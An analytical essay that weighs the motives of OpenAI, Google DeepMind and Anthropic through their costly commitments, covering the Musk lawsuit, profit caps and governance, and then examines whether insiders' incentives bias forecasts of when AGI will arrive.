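Until someone runs a survey like that, the best evidence of the labs' motives is what they have given up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they are building AGI to benefit humanity. A company that only wanted money would have good reason to say the same, so the claim becomes more credible the more people sacrifice for it.

The economist Michael Spence set out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as less able students find the degree too hard to be worth getting. Similarly, a lab's sacrifice is evidence of its sincerity if a less sincere lab would refuse to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for caution is worth $2 billion to a lab. Every lab will promise to be careful, because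 a promise costs nothing, but only a lab that values the extra safety at more than $3 billion will accept a six-month delay that costs $5 billion.

The test works badly when one act serves two motives, and much of what the labs have done is like that.

### OpenAI against Google, then against Musk

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought AI was almost certainly coming and that someone other than Google should build it first. According to TechEmails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff got "startup-like compensation if it works". The plan therefore combined a public purpose with a chance of private wealth from the start.

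Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes Musk as obsessed with the danger of Demis Hassabis and Google dominating the technology. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no duty to earn a financial return. Some of its staff gave up higher pay to join. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google, later told The New York Times he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, though his salary was still very high.

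By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. The talks broke down over who would run it. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, had proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11 per cent each. But they feared that he "could become a dictator", according to an email quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*.

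Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which was trying to win a lawsuit. The investor Vinod Khosla supports it in *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), saying Musk seemed to want OpenAI as "a private fiefdom". But Khosla admits that he wasn't privy to the arguments, and he has made a fortune from OpenAI.

Refusing Musk's terms appears to have cost OpenAI a major funder. Musk, who by his own count had supplied 70 per cent of its cash, left in February 2018. That December he emailed the founders that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to OpenAI. Three months later they announced a new company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited profit.

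### Brockman's private notes

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case made public a founder's private notes about his own motives, which outsiders rarely see. People have less reason to try to look good in a journal than in a mission statement, but they also write down passing thoughts they never act on.

In the late summer of 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", as Fortune (2026) reports. Refusing Musk therefore kept OpenAI out of one man's control and preserved Brockman's chance of becoming a billionaire. The notes suggest that both mattered to him, but an outsider who saw only the refusal could not tell which mattered more.

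Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion and that he had put in no money for it. He said that $1 billion would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Brockman had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

Other notes show that in November 2017 Brockman and Sutskever concluded that they "truly want the b-corp", a kind of company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Brockman wrote that he didn't want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed course three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that Musk would correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company.

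OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and argues that Musk's lawyers quoted selectively. The longer version does help OpenAI. It shows that in September 2017 Musk himself was discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company, and that Brockman worried it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Brockman also ranked a for-profit company with suitable controls as his first choice, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something else third. Someone who cared only about money would have had little reason to put the nonprofit second.

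In the notes, Brockman also considered what Musk would give up for AGI. He assumed that Musk would not risk his own fortune on OpenAI, because Musk wouldn't give up on Mars. If Musk really believed that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman asked, "then why not?" Musk has since told the court that AGI was too dangerous to develop for profit, but he is building it inside SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* points out that he also led for-profit investors in a $97 billion bid for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets in 2025.

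### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge saw substantial evidence for the finding and had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

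Musk said he would appeal. Because other claims in the case, mostly about competition, were still open, he asked the judge on 19 May for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a review by lawyers written some time after 10 August, reports that she had not granted one and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI went to the appeals court that summer in a different suit, about trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

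The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether greed motivated OpenAI's founders. The testimony and the notes are still evidence of their motives, regardless of the deadline for suing.

### A cap on profit that did not last

In an unusual compromise, OpenAI created a company in 2019 whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap is a good example of a costly commitment, because investors would give up a great deal if the company did extremely well, though nothing if it did only fairly well.

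Khosla paid $50 million for 5 per cent of OpenAI when it was worth $1 billion. The cap would have limited his return to $5 billion. By the time of the trial OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the cap would have cost him money unless later share sales had reduced his stake to less than about 0.6 per cent.

But OpenAI had already dropped the cap in October 2025, when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose value has no upper limit. The nonprofit also received shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. Brockman testified in May that they were worth as much as $200 billion.

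Brockman defends this by saying it makes the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world, able to do far more good than the one Musk funded with $38 million. He is right about the money, but the nonprofit was also supposed to be able to stop the company. Its board tried to use that power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Two of the directors who had fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Altman now sits on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, which have the same members except for one person.

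The employees' threat is also hard to interpret. They may have thought the board was wrecking a good organisation, and many were loyal to Altman. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned.

On a charitable reading, OpenAI's leaders accepted a less purely nonprofit structure so that its mission could survive, and refused to let one powerful man control AGI. On a sceptical reading, they loosened each restraint once keeping it meant giving something up. The evidence on the cap and the board favours the sceptical reading. But nobody was offering the founders $30 billion in 2015, so this evidence doesn't show that they were insincere then.

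Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns against building AGI, told Axios that nobody could believe love of humanity was driving any of this. "It's power," he said. His explanation fits the struggle between Musk and Altman better than Molo's, since Musk was the world's richest man and had little need for OpenAI's profits. But Altman said in court that OpenAI began partly because its founders thought no one person should control AGI, and someone can sincerely hold that view while still wanting to be in charge.

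### DeepMind's search for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders tried to restrain it by securing a promise of an ethics board, but the board achieved very little. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes the board's first meeting, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. Musk came away convinced that the board was worthless, and he helped found OpenAI a few months later.

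*The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis, follows the DeepMind founders' repeated failed attempts to win independent oversight from Google. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported how those attempts ended. DeepMind's managers had negotiated for years over a separate legal structure, possibly one that nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis then told his staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

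On a charitable reading, Hassabis and his colleagues spent years on a cause that would not have made them richer, and lost a good deal of their employer's goodwill over it. People who cared only about computers and salaries would have dropped the matter, because they already had both.

A sceptic would point out that independence would have shifted power from Google to the founders. The clearest test of their motives came when Google refused. Hassabis could have resigned in protest, but he stayed, and two years later he took charge of an enlarged Google DeepMind, which combined his lab with Google's other main AI group. Staying gave him computers that no independent lab could have matched, and perhaps more influence over safety than he would have had outside, but it also meant that Google lost nothing by refusing.

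He had little to bargain with because DeepMind depended on Google's money. The lab lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google covered the losses, so DeepMind couldn't easily back a request for independence with a threat to leave.

Google's promise to keep DeepMind's work out of defence didn't last either. Hassabis made the promise a condition of selling his company in 2014, which is good evidence that he meant it at the time. But in the spring of 2026 the Pentagon reached an agreement that lets it use Google's Gemini models, which Google DeepMind builds, for "any lawful government purpose".

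### Anthropic's money and Anthropic's votes

Anthropic, founded by people who had worked at OpenAI, has been a public benefit corporation from the start, never a nonprofit. Its directors may therefore weigh the public good against profit. Its filing to sell shares, published on 26 October 2026, shows who would have the power to make that trade-off.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, so they gain nothing when the share price rises. On most other matters, a single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and it belongs to a company whose members are Anthropic's seven founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders.

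Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders can do this without losing the special vote, which they keep until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

Anthropic expects to be worth about $1.5 trillion, so a founder who owned 1 per cent of it would give away $12 billion under the pledge and keep $3 billion. Few people could tell the difference between living on $3 billion and living on $15 billion, but somebody who mainly wanted to be as rich as possible wouldn't make the pledge. The founders also hold almost equal numbers of shares, between 241 million and 245 million each, although chief executives usually end up with more than their colleagues.

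The pledge is much weaker evidence about power, because the founders give up none. Someone who already had enough money and wanted to control the most important technology in the world could sign it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the filing's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Investors can neither force the founders to cut corners for faster profits nor stop them if they seem reckless.

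The trust could stop them in principle, because it chooses most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. It is unclear how secure the trust is. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper's warning that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. The October filing sets no end date for the trust's powers but allows changes to them. OpenAI's experience in 2023 also suggests that the right to fire a chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave with him, a situation Anthropic's trust has never faced.

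A pledge to give away shares is also only a promise until the shares are given. This one will be easy to check, because once Anthropic is listed, American law will require its directors and top executives to report gifts of shares within days.

### Customers, contracts and delays

Anthropic also passed up a chance to release Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users within a year. Anthropic could not have known how much it was giving up, and Claude might not have done as well if it had come out first.

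It has also lost government business. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 because the company wanted to limit how the military used its models, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios, rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's refusal comes closer to meeting Spence's test than anything else the three labs have done, because other companies faced the same choice and took the contracts. The refusal probably won Anthropic some customers and recruits too, but that seems unlikely to have been the motive, given how much a hostile government can harm a company.

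The training delay is harder to judge. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, though smaller-scale research continues.

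In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of the six weeks. The small effect is not surprising, because only one company has delayed one training run, while its own smaller experiments and its rivals' large ones continue.

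If the next model would add $20 billion a year to Anthropic's sales, six weeks without it would cost the company about $2.3 billion, less whatever it earned by using the idle chips to serve existing customers. Critics can fairly say that a three-day delay will not save anyone, but the test of a motive is what the company gives up for it. Giving up that much suggests the concern is real, because a company that was only pretending to care could have found something cheaper.

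Still, announcing a delay also made Anthropic look responsible at a convenient moment. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and five days earlier Axios had reported that some of its employees favoured handing authority to superintelligent systems. The delay may also be less of a sacrifice if Anthropic needed the time anyway. Large training runs often start late, and outsiders don't know how ready this one was. Extending the delay while a rival pulled ahead would be much stronger evidence of the company's stated motives.

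### Staff who gave up their shares

Individual employees' conduct is sometimes clearer evidence of motive than a company's, because individuals have fewer reasons for what they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to The New York Times that June. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, so the refusal cost him nothing, but he could not have known that when he refused.

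Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before any of his shares had vested. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

The people who resigned were plainly sincere, but their resignations are weak evidence of their former colleagues' motives. Someone with a large fortune can resign more easily than someone with a mortgage and unvested shares, so resignations partly reflect who can afford to leave. Some people also stay because they believe they can do more good inside. Resignations are better evidence about the companies. When the person who writes the safety reports leaves and complains about the culture, outsiders learn something the reports probably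 didn't include.

### Whether computing power explains it

All three labs ended up depending on investors or a corporate owner, although their founders started with different plans. One explanation is that AGI research needs so much computing power that it pushes any lab towards profit, whatever its founders want. If so, the sceptical reading of OpenAI is unfair, because its leaders had no real choice.

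The amounts involved make this plausible. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, about 11,000 times what Musk gave OpenAI. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest charities in the world, planned to spend about $9 billion in 2026, which would cover roughly six months of Anthropic's current computing bill. In November 2017 Musk told Brockman, probably correctly, that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI wanted $10 billion.

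But Brockman's notes from that month suggest the need was not yet pressing. He thought OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He and Sutskever wanted the for-profit company anyway. In the same notes, Altman tells them he cares most about keeping them motivated, and that if they would be unhappy in a nonprofit they should work out the other structure. The founders did foresee needing billions later, so planning ahead is a fair explanation, though not the only one in the notes.

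The cost of computing power also doesn't explain who received the shares. OpenAI needed investors to pay for chips, and investors wanted a return, but neither required giving Brockman a stake that grew to $30 billion. Altman, who ran the same company, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he held no equity in it. Competition for talent better explains the staff shares, since Google and Facebook were offering researchers very high pay. Altman had planned for that competition in his first email to Musk, before OpenAI had any computing bills. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that people at nonprofits usually accept lower pay because they believe in the mission, but OpenAI's founders seem to have decided early on that belief in the mission would not be enough to attract researchers.

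So the cost of computing would probably have pushed any leading lab towards investors and customers. That doesn't mean OpenAI had to drop its cap on profits, merge its two boards or make its founders billionaires. Records of its negotiations with investors in 2025 could help to settle how much of this was necessary. If investors refused to put in money while the cap remained, OpenAI had to choose between keeping it and paying for chips. But OpenAI gave up more than it needed to if they would have accepted a higher cap. The trial revealed a great deal about 2017 but much less about these negotiations.

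Labs with other sources of money provide a second kind of evidence. DeepSeek's money came from its founder's hedge fund, and it gave its models away, as this explanation predicts. DeepMind had Google's money and still came under pressure to make products, which suggests that a lab's conduct depends on its owner's wishes as well as its need for money. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero will be a more direct test. Its $200 million from two governments would pay for about four days of Anthropic's computing. If it can raise billions without offering anyone a profit, later founders will find it harder to say that they had to offer one.

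## Whether motives bias forecasts of when AGI will arrive

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". He expected that, in the visible future, they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Simon and Allen Newell published the lecture in 1958, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. Its four predictions for the next ten years included that a computer would be world chess champion and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. According to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, the best chess programs of 1968 still played well below master level, and IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, about thirty years late. A good candidate for the theorem came in 1996, also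 about thirty years late, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years.

Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985 also failed, and machines still can't do all of it in 2026.

Simon knew as much about AI as anyone alive, but his forecast was still wrong. He may have underestimated the problem rather than believed what he wanted to believe, although he had staked his reputation on thinking machines. According to a 2016 review by Open Philanthropy, many early researchers thought that finding out how people think would be a minor problem, which they would solve within a few years.

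Other computer scientists were more cautious. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled them in the early 1970s, their answers suggested that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. His poll covered about ten times as many people as made the public predictions that survive from before 1980. The early field looks very optimistic partly because the people who made public predictions were the optimists.

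### Three explanations for short timelines

People who work on AGI usually expect it sooner than other people do. One explanation is a selection effect, in which people who already think AGI is near are more likely to make a career of it. For example, the guesses of equally well-informed students might be spread evenly between 10 and 100 years. If only those who expect AGI within 40 years enter the field, its average forecast will be 25 years, compared with 55 for all the students, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

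Another explanation is that working at a lab influences people's forecasts. Someone who joins a lab works all day with people who expect AGI soon, and may own shares that will be worth more if it does arrive soon. Either could shorten their forecast without any new evidence.

Insiders may also simply have more knowledge. They use models months before the public does and see which experiments failed.

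All three explanations can be true at once, but each predicts something different.

| | When people join a lab | After they join | When the dates arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | They already expect AGI sooner than their peers | Their forecasts change no more than other people's | They are usually too early, unless the optimists happened to be right |
| Influence | They agree with their peers | Their forecasts get shorter, and lengthen again if they leave | They are usually too early |
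| Knowledge | They agree with their peers | They move towards dates that outsiders adopt later | They are more accurate than outsiders |

### Forecasts timed to a lifetime

If hope distorts forecasts, people who want AGI to save them from death might expect it to arrive shortly before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes. She had looked up people who publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds, and found that each expected it around the time they would turn 70. Nobody kept her data, according to *The Maes-Garreau Law* by AI Impacts, a research project that studies how AI is likely to develop.

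Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of these. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, put human-level AI within five years of that date. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each predictor's expected death, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that range.

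AI Impacts later removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the collection and added some missing predictions, leaving 65 predictions. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait is −0.017, which is close to zero. If people predicted that AI would arrive around the time of their own deaths, a 60-year-old would expect it about 30 years sooner than a 30-year-old would.

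These results are good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but they don't rule out others. A 30-year-old who longs for a cure for ageing could move a forecast from 2090 to 2045 and still pass both tests, because 2045 is well before the end of a normal life. AI Impacts also notes that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from dying, so the law might still hold for forecasts of uploading or the singularity. It suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

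Armstrong and Sotala found that about a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That timing is suspiciously convenient for researchers, since it makes their work seem relevant but leaves little chance that they will be proved wrong before they retire. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. If correct, it would have counted against the knowledge explanation. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had apparently misread a column recording how people reached their predictions as one recording who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged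 the mistake. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by field, 54 per cent of those from AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those from other AI researchers and 13 per cent of those from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median predicted date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The samples were tiny, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and 6 people in each of the remaining groups. The predictions were also made over at least 12 years, so some of the gap may come from when people made them.

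People who chose to work on AGI expected it much sooner than colleagues in neighbouring fields, as selection bias would predict. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this bias accounts for at most about two decades of difference between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. According to the paper, expertise could also explain the gap. Someone working on general systems might understand them better than someone working on speech recognition.

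The public predictions people hear can also be biased even if every forecaster is objective, because people choose whether to make one. Someone who expects AGI in a century has a less exciting book to write than someone who expects it in ten years, and may never mention it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* finds that surveys give somewhat later dates than public statements by similar people, by less than a decade.

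Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reduced this problem by polling four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how likely superintelligence would be within 30 years after that.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
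| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2050 | 50% |

The 2050 date for the most-cited researchers comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040, but that looks like a copying error because all three of its dates for that group match those for the whole sample.

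The AGI enthusiasts expected human-level AI only eight to ten years earlier than the others did. The groups differed much more about what would follow, and most of the enthusiasts were nearly certain that superintelligence would arrive within a generation. Selection could easily explain this, because people who doubt that AGI matters rarely go to conferences about it. The enthusiasts also strongly influenced the poll's combined median of 2040, often quoted as the view of "experts", because they supplied more than 40 per cent of the 170 replies. Only 10 per cent of the Greek association's members answered, so their median may not represent the association.

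### How wording moves a forecast

Katja Grace and her colleagues later ran much larger surveys, of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the year with a 50 per cent chance as 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date had moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey.

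ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so researchers outside the labs moved sharply towards the labs' view after seeing something the labs already knew about. This is what we would expect if the knowledge explanation is right, though excitement about ChatGPT may also have played a part.

The surveys also show that such dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked other participants when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so this date should be close to the one for tasks, but in 2023 it was 2116, which is 69 years later. Participants who answered about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

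A smaller change, in how the question was posed, also affected the forecasts. Some participants saw fixed dates and gave the probability that machines would do every task by then, while others saw fixed probabilities and gave the dates. The 50 per cent point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second, a difference about as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in AI Impacts' data. Comparing insiders with outsiders therefore means little unless both groups answered the same question.

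Background affected the answers too. Participants who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than other participants did. Inside information is unlikely to explain this gap, so people's existing attitudes probably affect their forecasts.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

A poll that Anthropic published in October 2026 put the same questions to insiders and outsiders. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, polled in August. The figure for adults rose to 44 per cent in a new sample in September.

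The two groups mostly agreed about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of adults. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if better access to models explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about current AI.

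This argument against the knowledge explanation is clever but not conclusive. Staff can often try models before release, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out, and may know how much better the next one is. That knowledge would affect their expectations for next year more than their view of products already on sale.

The poll also asked about eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. Among adults who had never used AI, 28 per cent expected it to manage at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 56 per cent of those who regularly used AI at work and 96 per cent of Anthropic's staff. Expectations were higher among people who used AI, but regular users were still 40 points below the staff. Some of that gap could come from the staff's more advanced tools, and some from the kind of person who applies to Anthropic. The staff also have a financial interest, because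 the company's value depends on what people expect AI to do. The staff poll was internal, so an employee who doubted the company's forecasts might have hesitated to say so.

### Forecasters with less at stake

If financial interest were the main cause of short timelines, skilled forecasters outside the industry should expect AGI much later than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel that includes "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

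Superforecasters, who have less at stake than experts, expected AGI slightly sooner when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both groups in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The institute had asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. To count, AI would have to do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and most of the panel would have to agree that it had happened.

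Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and each group put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Once the possibility of no AGI this century is included, the experts' median views imply an even chance of AGI only by about 2057. These dates don't contradict the Anthropic staff's answers, since an AI could make a great discovery in chemistry long before it could outperform nine in ten accountants.

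The institute also asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, in the summer of 2025 and nine months later, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap halved because the superforecasters, who are outsiders to the field, raised their ratings more. This fits the knowledge explanation, though the experts include academics and policy researchers as well as people from AI companies.

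Forecasts of economic growth suggest caution in interpreting the Anthropic poll. Sacher and colleagues used people's answers to other questions to calculate the growth they implicitly expected in 2030. IT之家 gives medians of 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for US adults. A separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its partners, which included 69 economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts, asked about growth directly, and the median in every group was 2.5 per cent a year. Some of the staff's apparent optimism may come from the calculation, because the public's calculated figure was also more than double the 2.5 per cent from direct answers.

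### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts whose dates have passed are a better test of what forecasters know. Most famous forecasts, including Vinge's, can't be scored yet, but a few by heads of AI companies can.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023: within two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Largely right |
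| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years | April 2026 | Too early |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI would write all code for software engineers within a year | March 2026 | Too early |

Amodei's forecast about code was right about the direction. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading labs, but people were still writing some of it there and much more elsewhere. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a survey from August 2025, five months after the forecast, in which 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their tasks to Claude. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so the survey doesn't directly contradict Amodei, but it shows that even his own company was far from handing over most engineering work to AI.

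In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That period has just begun. AI has reached this level in parts of mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines.

Three scored forecasts are far too few to estimate a success rate, and people remember bold forecasts that failed more easily than modest ones that came true. Company heads often say that something "could" happen, which protects them if it doesn't.

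People outside the labs have made large errors in the other direction. In 2022, researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs from a description in around 2027, but it could arguably do so by 2023. In the 2023 survey, reported in Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint, researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of a breakthrough that nobody could sensibly date.

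AI progress can overtake forecasts even while a survey is still open. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

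Outsiders don't always underestimate AI progress. When Grace and colleagues compared their newer surveys with one from 2016, the expected dates had moved later for 15 of 18 tasks. Judging when AI has achieved something can also be "hard and subjective", as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found when grading such forecasts.

In these examples, company heads expected broad changes, such as AI replacing programmers, too soon, while outsiders expected AI to manage specific, easily checked tasks later than it did. Insiders may know more about technical progress but underestimate how much else a job involves. With so few cases, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

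### Following the same people

The best way to separate the explanations is to record the same people's forecasts before they join a lab, while they work there and after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is an informal example. In August 2021, before he joined the company, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He already had short timelines when he joined, as selection predicts, and he kept them after he left. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that he moved his forecast to a later date during 2025 and to an earlier one in 2026, so loyalty to an employer or to his own past predictions didn't keep it fixed.

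Any such study would need a comparison group, because researchers' forecasts change even when they stay in the same job. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the researchers who had answered Grace's 2016 survey. A member of the team, commenting on *2022 AI expert survey results*, says they asked these researchers exactly the same question as before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the group's median date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. If those researchers had all joined a lab in 2016, someone might have concluded that working there makes people expect human-level AI later.

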